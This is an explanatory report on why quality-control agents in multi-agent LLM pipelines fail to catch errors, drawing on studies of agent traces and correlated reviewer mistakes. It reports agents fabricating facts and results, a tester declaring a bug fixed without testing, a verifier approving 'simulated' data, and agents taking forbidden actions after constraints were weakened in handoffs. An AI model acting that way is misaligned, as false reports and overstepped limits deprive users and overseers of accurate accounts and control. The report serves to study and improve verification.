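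*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives a similar example of a program that unlocks a door when someone enters a valid password. It keeps unauthorised people out of an office where the staff keep their passwords secret. In a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them, the same program may let the wrong people in, even though it still meets its specification.

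The request may also be ambiguous. Jackson (1997) points out in *The meaning of requirements* that words such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. Similarly, someone has to decide whether "lost customer" includes a customer whose contract lapsed on Friday and who signed a new one on Monday.

Judging a plan is difficult even when the request is clear. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used one AI judge to score the quality of an agent's plan and another to score how closely the agent followed it. With hand-written instructions, the plan-quality judge found 52.4% of the plan-quality errors that people had marked in a set of research tasks. Automatic tuning of its instructions raised this to 76.2%.

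### Four kinds of plan flaw

The simplest plan flaw is an omitted constraint, a condition that the user stated and the planner left out. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage this does when the check is exact. In the paper's pipeline, one agent read a business request, such as one about access to IT systems, and listed its mandatory requirements. Each entry had a word-for-word quotation and a rule that ordinary code could evaluate. Other agents then chose values for a few settings, and the code tested the final decision against every rule on the list.

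Even when nobody tampered with the messages, the pipeline running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement in 7 of 48 runs (14.6%). This never happened when the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, so the violations came from requirements that the agent had missed or translated into the wrong rule. The agent's own lists captured 85.1% of the requirements.

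For this model, an exact check against an imperfect list was still much better than no check, which left 56.2% of runs ending in a violation. But much of the improvement came from refusing to act, and two other models had more violations with the check than without it. With gpt-oss-20b, violations occurred in 11.1% of runs with the check and 2.8% without it, and with gemma-4-12b the figures were 16.7% and 8.3%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether those differences could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a wrong rule can cause the code to send a correct decision back for "repair".

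In a wrong interpretation, the planner keeps the user's condition but gives it another meaning. In the customer example, the planner took "lost" to mean "cancelled". If the manager had written "include lapsed contracts" and the planner had dropped those words, the flaw would have been an omitted constraint. The brief and the answer would look the same in both cases, so a QC agent needs to see the user's request to tell which mistake the planner made.

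A wrong decomposition splits the task into steps that don't fit together. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives an example from a test of questions that require several lookups. The question asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The worker correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The planner's next step asked for a navigator who was the father of someone connected with that region. The step after that asked who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the previous step, even though that step could only return a person.

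The worker answered those two steps with Giovanni Battista Caviglia and James Cook. Both passed their checks because each was a name of the right type that appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The last step used up its budget without finding anything. The pipeline released no wrong answer, but none of its checks identified the plan as the cause of the failure. Comparing the steps would have revealed the mismatch between a person and a region.

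The planner can also garble the task when it writes the brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked a pipeline for the release years of lists of titles. One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The planner was GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 whose training data ended before the book came out. It told the worker to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron, and the worker correctly answered 2015. The pipeline had no QC agent, but one that saw only the brief would have looked up the song and approved the answer.

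GPT-5 found the right year for 91% of books from 2026 when it searched by itself and for 60% when it had to delegate each search. Garbled briefs were one of several causes of the drop. The planner also received only the worker's final answer, so it often couldn't detect that a search had failed.

A handoff can also weaken a constraint without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes handoffs that turned a missing authorisation into an optional check, and an expired exception into a precedent for carrying on. In the paper's "ownership deferral" condition, 76.7% of constraints lost their force and agents took a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. When agents received the constraints directly, every constraint kept its force and no agent took a forbidden action. A QC agent that reads only the weakened brief would see a step that the worker was free to skip.

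### Zave and Jackson's distinction

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the underlying distinction in their January 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises three of the paper's definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants. Domain knowledge describes the world as it is, with or without the new software. A specification describes something that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirements.

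Jackson writes the relationship between them as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where *E* stands for the facts about the environment, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* must follow from *E* and *S* together. Whether the finished program satisfies *S* is a separate question.

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The software can only read a sensor and switch the motor on or off. As the car rises, the sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brakes wear and the car travels 10 inches instead of 8, it stops 1.75 inches too high, even though the software still does exactly what its specification requires.

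In an agent pipeline, the brief acts as the worker's specification, *S*. A QC agent that compares the output with the brief checks whether the output satisfies *S*, but not whether *S* and the assumptions about the environment, *E*, are enough to guarantee the requirement, *R*. The customer brief would have been adequate if every departing customer had cancelled, but that assumption about the environment was false.

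### Which gaps a QC agent can close

Sion and April build on this distinction to divide the distance between what people need and what software does in use into four gaps. The customer example can illustrate each one:

| Gap | What differs | Example | Can a QC agent close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The user's need and the specification | The manager means all losses, but the brief covers only cancellations | Not by checking the output, though it can raise questions |
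| Conformance | The specification and the output | The worker counts the wrong quarter | Yes |
| Evaluation | The tests the worker sees and the full specification | The query gives the right total for a sample month but fails on other months | Only if the worker can't see the QC agent's tests |
| Model | The assumed conditions and the real ones | The query assumes that staff record cancellations promptly, but some arrive weeks late | No, because the evidence comes from actual use |

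Checking can directly close only the conformance gap. For the requirement gap, Sion and April have a person approve a list of what the software must demonstrate before release. For the model gap, they rely on evidence from the running system.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives an example of a model gap. A car's controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day a controller that passes a test against its specification could still release the brake when the driver doesn't want to move.

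Where the requirement gap begins depends on which document counts as the specification. Easterbrook treats comparing the specification with the stated requirements as part of verification, and a QC agent that has the full requirements can attempt it. The QC agent could have found the flaw by comparing documents, without talking to the manager, but only if the firm had written down that lapsed contracts count as losses.

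### Can a capable reviewer infer what the user meant?

A good reviewer can do more than compare documents. An experienced analyst who saw the cancellation brief might immediately ask about lapsed contracts, and a capable model might too, since it has probably read many reports on customer loss. The information limit applies only when two different requests leave the reviewer with identical material, and in practice they often leave different clues.

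Clues to a flawed plan can appear in the output, such as a customer count that doesn't add up, or in the logs. When Stojanovska and colleagues asked for the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, the planner, GPT-5, told the worker to look for a film. The worker's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the planner, which had received only the final answer, accepted the guess. A QC agent with access to the searches would have had good reason to question the brief, although the worker had seen the same evidence and ignored it.

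Inference is much harder when a wrong plan produces an ordinary-looking answer. Nothing about the year 2015 suggests that the user wanted a novel rather than a song, and 120 is a believable number of lost customers. The reviewer then has to rely on what people usually mean, which works for common requests but tends to fail when the user has an unusual need or the firm has its own rules. If company policy caps payments at $4,000, a $5,000 payment looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

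Stojanovska and colleagues found that this type of guess can be much less accurate for recent books. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it often added what kind of work a title was, such as a novel or a film. For books from 2014 to 2019, 93% of these additions were correct, compared with 6% for books from 2026. These guesses came from a planner, not a reviewer, and a newer model would recognise more of the books. But a reviewer that guesses at a firm's private definitions and unwritten exceptions is in a similar position, because these are usually missing from any model's training data.

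A reviewer that relies on its own guess can also reject correct work. In one book task, a worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The planner's own guess was 2022, and it concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Planners challenged at most 0.3% of correct answers this way, but those questions had public answers that a worker could look up. When the disagreement is about what the user meant, the reviewer may have to ask the user.

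## What QC agents missed in recorded pipeline failures

Researchers can look for missed errors in traces, the full records of what each agent in a run wrote, did and received. Two studies have examined many traces. One sorted failures into types and counted them, and the other followed individual errors from their origin to the end of the run. Many of the pipelines had no dedicated QC agent, so a "verification failure" in these studies can also mean that a worker or planner checked its own work badly.

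### How MAST sorted 1,642 runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 ways teams of agents fail. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They started without fixed categories and named the failures they saw until they found no new types. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

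OpenAI's o1 model then applied the list to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. In a comparison with the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and they had marked 83% of the failures it reported. Three of the 14 types concern verification:

| Failure type | What happens | Share of all failures marked |
|---|---|---|
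| Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | An agent checks the work, but badly | 9.1% |

The percentages for the 14 types add up to 100, so they are shares of all failures o1 marked, not of runs. The share of runs with a given failure can be much higher. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, had incorrect verification in 12 of 100 runs with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and in 69 of 100 with the smaller and older CodeLlama-7B.

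Most of the models in the collection, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025. The rates therefore come from much weaker agents than those in use now, and the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

### Reviews that missed the point of the task

ChatDev's agents include a reviewer and a tester, and its testing phase involves both reading the code and running it. It still produced a chess program that passed its reviews but had runtime bugs and did not follow the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers only checked whether code compiled or still had "TODO" comments, even when told to verify it thoroughly.

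The reviewers checked form and some of the execution but didn't compare the program with what the user had asked for. Information was missing about the lapsed contracts in the customer example, but the rules of chess are public, and any of these models could have recited them.

A chess program from MetaGPT, another framework modelled on a software company, shows how tests can miss the same thing. The recorded tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each check that the program allows one move. None checks that the program refuses an illegal move, so a program that let every piece move anywhere would pass them all.

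Running the work also doesn't catch mistakes in the inputs. In one arithmetic problem, a shopper buys an aquarium for \$10, some rocks and coral, 20 fish, and fish food. The problem doesn't give the price of the fish. The agent entered 20 fish as \$20, ran a short program that returned 43, and reported a total of \$43. Running the program again would only have confirmed the addition.

An agent can calculate the right answer during a review and still not use it. In one problem, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five of them, so 49 hours of work remain. One agent answered 14. It then reviewed another agent's correct solution and objected that the calculation should be 84 − 35 = 49, "not 84 - (7 x 5) = 49", although the two calculations are equivalent. It rated its confidence in this feedback at 10 out of 10 and kept its own answer of 14.

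More review phases seem to reduce verification failures. With GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks, MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev, which has separate phases for review and testing. But MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures in the other two categories, system design and coordination between agents, so a pipeline with better checking can still have more failures overall.

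### What ChatDev gained from a review loop

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, again with GPT-4o, on 32 programming tasks that ranged from a body-mass calculator to chess. In one version, they rewrote the agents' instructions so that only senior agents could end a discussion and the tester had to cover special cases instead of settling for "generic and superficial" ones. In another, they replaced ChatDev's single pass through its phases with a loop that returned to earlier phases until the CTO agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

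| Version | Tasks solved, of 32 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% |
| Rewritten instructions | 11 | 34.4% |
| Review loop with CTO approval | 13 | 40.6% |

The 15.6% gain that the paper reports for the loop is in percentage points and amounts to five more tasks, few enough that chance could explain it. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, the loop raised the score from 89.6% to 91.5%.

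The paper's main text describes the change as an added check against the task's high-level objective. The appendix describes only the loop and the CTO's approval. Since the loop also gave the agents more rounds to fix the program, the experiment can't show that the added check caused the improvement.

A similar experiment on 200 school mathematics problems found less benefit from a separate verifier. With GPT-4, the original pair of agents solved 84.75%. Better-organised instructions, including a section telling the agent to verify its own answer, raised this to 89.75%. A team of three, in which only a verifier could end the discussion, reached 85.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, each change brought the score to about 89%. The instructions changed in several ways at once, so the self-check may not explain the whole gain, but adding a verifier did no better than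 improving the instructions.

### Failed checks in newer models

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in computer systems. They found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models they tested. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates for the same three models:

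| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

These were mainly checks by the agent that did the work. Incorrect checks are also linked to failure partly by definition. If an agent checks a wrong answer and accepts it, the run fails and the check counts as incorrect, but a successful run cannot contain that mistake. The figures for successful runs may therefore be more informative. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs included an incorrect check, so a correct result is weak evidence that the checking behind it was sound.

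### Where the errors began

MAST labels describe how a run went wrong, but not where the error came from or what could have exposed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) followed the main error through each of 95 failed runs to try to identify both.

Seven of the runs came from the MAST collection. The other 88 came from Who&When, a collection of failed attempts at questions that require web searches and other tools. Of those, 29 were runs of Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web browser agent, a programmer and other specialists. The remaining 59 were runs of CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question. Both collections date from 2025, so this study also describes older agents.

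Claude read each trace in full and filled in a 38-field form. It looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, and recorded what evidence contradicted that error, whether any agent noticed, and what happened next. Every entry that named a step had to cite a specific place in the trace so a reader could check it.

In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically came after a further 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, the error would enter at about step 9 and the failure would appear at about step 43. A QC agent that sees only the finished work would start checking more than 30 steps after the error.

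In 40 of the 95 errors, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. Another 25 were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact or result it had never obtained, or gave a tool a made-up value such as a placeholder for a password. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager passed its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the experts never saw the real question. These ten failures are plan flaws of the type described in the previous section.

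People had already marked the step they considered decisive in each Who&When run. Claude traced the failure to an earlier step in 37 of the 88 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step relied on.

### Evidence that nobody acted on

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on; together these make up 88% of the 68. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

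*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example from HyperAgent, a system in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. The task was to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, that made a slider stop other controls from responding. The agent responsible for testing wrote a script that opened a chart window, which someone would have had to operate by hand. The only output was a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem "has been resolved", but ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner declared the solution tested and closed the task, even though the end of the report showed that nobody had tested the slider.

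MAST labels this run "disobey role specification" and "information withholding". Neither is a verification failure, so a count of verification labels would leave the run out.

In the other 27 runs, nothing in the trace contradicted the error, so a QC agent would not have found it just by reading the trace more carefully. The agent would have needed a new test, a fresh search or information from the user.

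The high share of ignored evidence is hard to generalise from because the study included only failed runs. When an agent notices a contradiction and corrects the error, the run is more likely to succeed and be left out of the sample. The study therefore shows how failures happened, but not how often agents ignore contradictions in general. Some evidence is also easier to recognise when the reader knows that the run failed.

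Crashes may account for part of the result. A text search of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When collection found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the experiment's software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Runs with such answers made up 55% of the Magentic-One runs that Claude annotated. Some agents in these runs might have used the evidence if the runs had continued. No QC agent could have checked the printed answers, because they appeared after the agents had stopped.

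Newer agents can still leave evidence unused. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and each had private files. The paper reports no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated calculations. One agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only the text another agent had quoted to it. A shopping agent noticed that a merchant's out-of-stock claim conflicted with a warehouse list showing available units, but it gave up on the purchase anyway.

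These agents weren't specifically assigned to review each other's work, so the result doesn't measure how a QC agent would perform. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that checks happened only when the rules of the exchange required them, for example when a program compared two results. That is a reason to make checking an explicit step rather than rely on agents to do it unprompted.

### One label, five kinds of error

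Claude also assigned MAST labels to the 95 runs, and 44 of them received "incorrect verification". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced these 44 failures to five kinds of error. In each case an agent approved something it should have questioned, but it would have needed to look in a different place to find the problem:

| Origin of the error | Runs | What a check would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
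| Wrong decision, despite adequate information | 16 | Whether the decision fits the available evidence |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 16 | The source or log behind the claim |
| Task garbled when one agent passed it to another | 6 | The original request |
| Tool output misread or ignored | 4 | The tool output itself |
| Defective brief | 2 | Whether the brief would meet the user's need |

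Repeating the worker's reasoning is a poor check for most of these errors. Some verifiers in the study worked from the same inputs as the worker and reached the same wrong decision. Rechecking the calculations also won't catch a fabricated price, because they don't show where the price came from. To catch it, the QC agent has to ask for a source and open it.

The garbled tasks and defective briefs, eight runs in all, are plan flaws, so they call for checks that reach beyond the brief.

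This makes "improve verification" too vague to be useful advice. A developer who finds many incorrect verifications in a pipeline's records needs to know which of these errors led to them before deciding whether the QC agent needs the original request, the tool outputs or a way to look up sources. One kind of error can also lead to many different labels. Wrong decisions at the planning stage were among the three most common origins for each of the ten MAST labels the study analysed.

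### Why noticing the error was not enough

A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up.

The agents responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that its agents were stuck in a loop. It then gave them a different next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, and the loop returned in another form.

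As with the ignored evidence, this is partly because the sample contains only failed runs. If a response had completely removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The cases are still useful because they show what unsuccessful responses left in place.

Claude also judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 of the study's runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

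A QC agent that sends work back for another attempt may face the same difficulty. If its rejection reaches only a worker that still has the faulty brief, the second attempt will probably go wrong too. The rejection has to reach whoever can change the brief. A later section covers experiments that measured the effect of rejections.

### Which checks might have caught the errors

For each run, Claude listed the controls that could have detected the error and acted on it, and chose the most direct one:

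| Control | Could have reached the error, of 95 runs | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the worker did not use | 70 | 11 |
| Written task contract, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the real environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
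| Tests | 20 | 8 |

The independent judge is the closest match to a QC agent and applied to more of the errors than any other control, but it was seldom the most direct one. For example, a rule against storing facts without a source would stop most fabrications before any agent used them, while a judge might have to sort out their effects later. Tests applied to only about a fifth of the errors, partly because many of the tasks were research questions with no program to test.

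The judge can catch a wide range of failures only if it sees the evidence. Much of that evidence was in the outputs that the agents received during the run, so a QC agent that gets only the finished answer would miss it. But giving the QC agent those outputs conflicts with keeping its context independent, because they are part of the worker's conversation. A pipeline could pass on the raw tool outputs without the worker's commentary, though the study did not try this.

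A language model made all of these judgements, and no human annotators repeated them. Finding the origin of an error is hard for models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a separate collection of 2,518 runs in which the best of six leading models found the first mistake less than a third of the time. Agreement with the human labels in Who&When is more encouraging. Claude's origin was within one step of the decisive step in 59% of runs, though the figure was 45% for the long Magentic-One runs. The origin and the decisive step were not supposed to match exactly.

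The figures for controls are even less certain, because they describe what might have happened. A judge that receives the right evidence can still overlook it, as the agents in these runs did 60 times. Only rerunning the agents with a control in place would show whether it would have prevented a failure, and the study included no such reruns.

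## Why a second agent can repeat the first agent's mistake

A worker usually tries to fix the errors it notices, so the errors that reach a QC agent are mainly the ones the worker missed. If both agents tend to overlook the same things, the QC agent will catch a smaller share of those errors than of errors in general.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose the worker's own checks miss a share *a* of all errors, and the QC agent, tested on the same errors, misses a share *b*. If the misses are independent, both agents miss a share *ab*. The correlation *r* measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two agents miss exactly the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the overlap:

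P(both miss) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

If each agent misses 20% of errors, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The square root is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points, and 12% of errors get past both agents. Out of 1,000 errors, the worker catches 800 and passes on 200. An independent QC agent would miss 40 of those 200, but the correlated one misses 120. A developer who tested this QC agent on a random sample of errors would find that it missed 20% of them, but in the pipeline it would miss 60% of the errors it received.

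A less correlated QC agent is not always an improvement. If the replacement has a correlation of only 0.2 with the worker but misses 40% of errors, the two agents still jointly miss 11.9%. Accuracy also limits the harm from correlation, because two agents can't jointly miss more errors than the better one misses alone. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of agents with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both would be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and at most 5% of the time if they were not.

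### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voting program takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

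Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and another 17 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

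But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The paper's test statistic implies that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, and they thought none of these faults came from a defect in the specification. One explanation they gave was that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

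Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and said that N-version programming might still work but be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. Reviewing a program is a different job from writing one, but a reviewer can get the same difficult case wrong as the programmer did.

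### Three sources of correlation

Some correlation would probably remain between any two agents because some errors are hard for anyone to notice. A pipeline can add more in three ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| Source | Example | Fresh context | Another provider's model | Outside specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context | The QC agent reads the worker's argument that a case can't occur | removes it | little help if it reads the same argument | gives it something else to compare with |
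| Shared training | Both models have learned the same wrong rule | no help | helps if the other model knows the rule | helps if it states the rule |
| Shared wrong document | The brief counts only cancellations as lost customers | no help | little help | helps if it is correct and separate from the brief |

The specification has to come from outside because a planner that misread "lost" as "cancelled" would probably repeat the mistake in any acceptance criteria it wrote.

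There is less evidence that a fresh context reduces shared misses than the popularity of the method suggests. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. The main measure was F1, a score from 0% to 100% that is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two kinds of review also tended to find the same errors. Of the errors found by either, both found 59.9% on average, compared with 52.2% for two fresh sessions.

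The fresh session also left out the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's raw output. The clearest result was that a second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different providers learn from overlapping material, so they may share false beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

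The measure describes what happens once both models are wrong, while *r* describes how often their errors coincide. This measure matters most for a QC agent that works out its own answer and compares it with the worker's, because two different wrong answers at least produce a disagreement.

In the comparison of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often, other things being equal. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. More capable models may therefore be less diverse than you would expect from the number of providers, although the models compared date from 2025 or earlier.

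*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Gorbett and colleagues came closer to measuring *r* for two reviewers. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false statements, and read most of the judgements from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only a little lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, the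 correlation was also lower for different-family pairs (0.35 compared with 0.42), but they accepted more of the same false statements (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

The benefit was small because, under the formula, correlation accounted for about half of the joint acceptances, so a reduction of this size made a difference of roughly one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a reviewer simply because it comes from a different model family is a poor rule. However, the models were judging fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work.

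### Zietsman's experiments with unstated rules

Shared training matters most when the reviewer has to supply a rule from memory. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each with five Python functions containing one planted bug apiece. An AI reviewer examined every function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman wrote examples of the required behaviour as runnable tests, which caught every bug in all three experiments.

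The first experiment used five textbook bugs, including a search loop that stopped at the wrong point and a leap-year rule that mishandled century years. Claude caught all of them in every run. Claude had also written the code, so using the same model for both roles did not by itself lead to missed errors.

The second experiment used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude caught three of the five bugs in every run. It caught a fourth, in a calculation of how new shares dilute existing owners, in four of the five runs. In the fifth, the code estimated interest rates between two known points along a straight line instead of by the bond market's usual logarithmic method. Claude missed this bug in all five runs, each time raising a concern about the order of the data instead and declaring the code correct.

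An earlier attempt at this experiment failed because the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, which let Claude compare the code with them. Zietsman realised that the descriptions were acting as a specification and replaced them with neutral ones.

The third experiment gave five new functions to four reviewers, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Amazon Q, an Amazon coding assistant running an older Claude model. The table shows how many of five runs caught each bug:

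| Function with the bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel-reserve function swapped two numbers from the international aviation rules, requiring a 45-minute reserve for jets and 30 minutes for piston aircraft. Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones. Only Gemini caught the mistake. The medical function broke a diagnosis-coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis, and none of the 20 reviews caught it.

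Claude and Codex caught and missed exactly the same bugs, so using both would have caught no more than using either one alone. Adding Gemini would have caught one more bug. Repeating a review with the same reviewer would have helped little, because all five runs gave the same result in 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and bug. When a reviewer missed a bug in all five runs, a vote among those runs would have missed it too.

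Zietsman describes the results as directional and not statistically significant. The bugs were planted to test the hypothesis, and Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were, so the tests' perfect score is weak evidence of how an ordinary specification would perform. Two of the four reviewers were Claude models. The results could also depend on small clues in the code. Amazon Q caught the gas-day bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it. Every function contained a bug, so the experiments can't measure how often the reviewers would have rejected correct code.

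Unlike a company's private rules, the two missed rules are public, so a model could in principle have learned them. Zietsman argues that using a different model can reduce the correlation between the agents' mistakes, but only a specification gives the reviewer something besides the code to check against.

### Should the QC agent come from another provider?

Practitioners disagree about whether to rely on one provider, and the Claude Code team is a prominent example of a team that does. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the edited lines in a fresh context. Then several agents search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the process ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate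 review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the change, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The team then releases the change gradually and can quickly undo it.

Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The process has many layers, so these figures don't show how much the AI reviewers contributed. The votes can remove false alarms, but they can't catch a problem that none of the agents searching for bugs noticed.

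In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude, and that five copies of one model share its blind spots. In paddo's own workflow, a model from another provider reviews the code after Claude does. The log covers 51 of these reviews over five weeks. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

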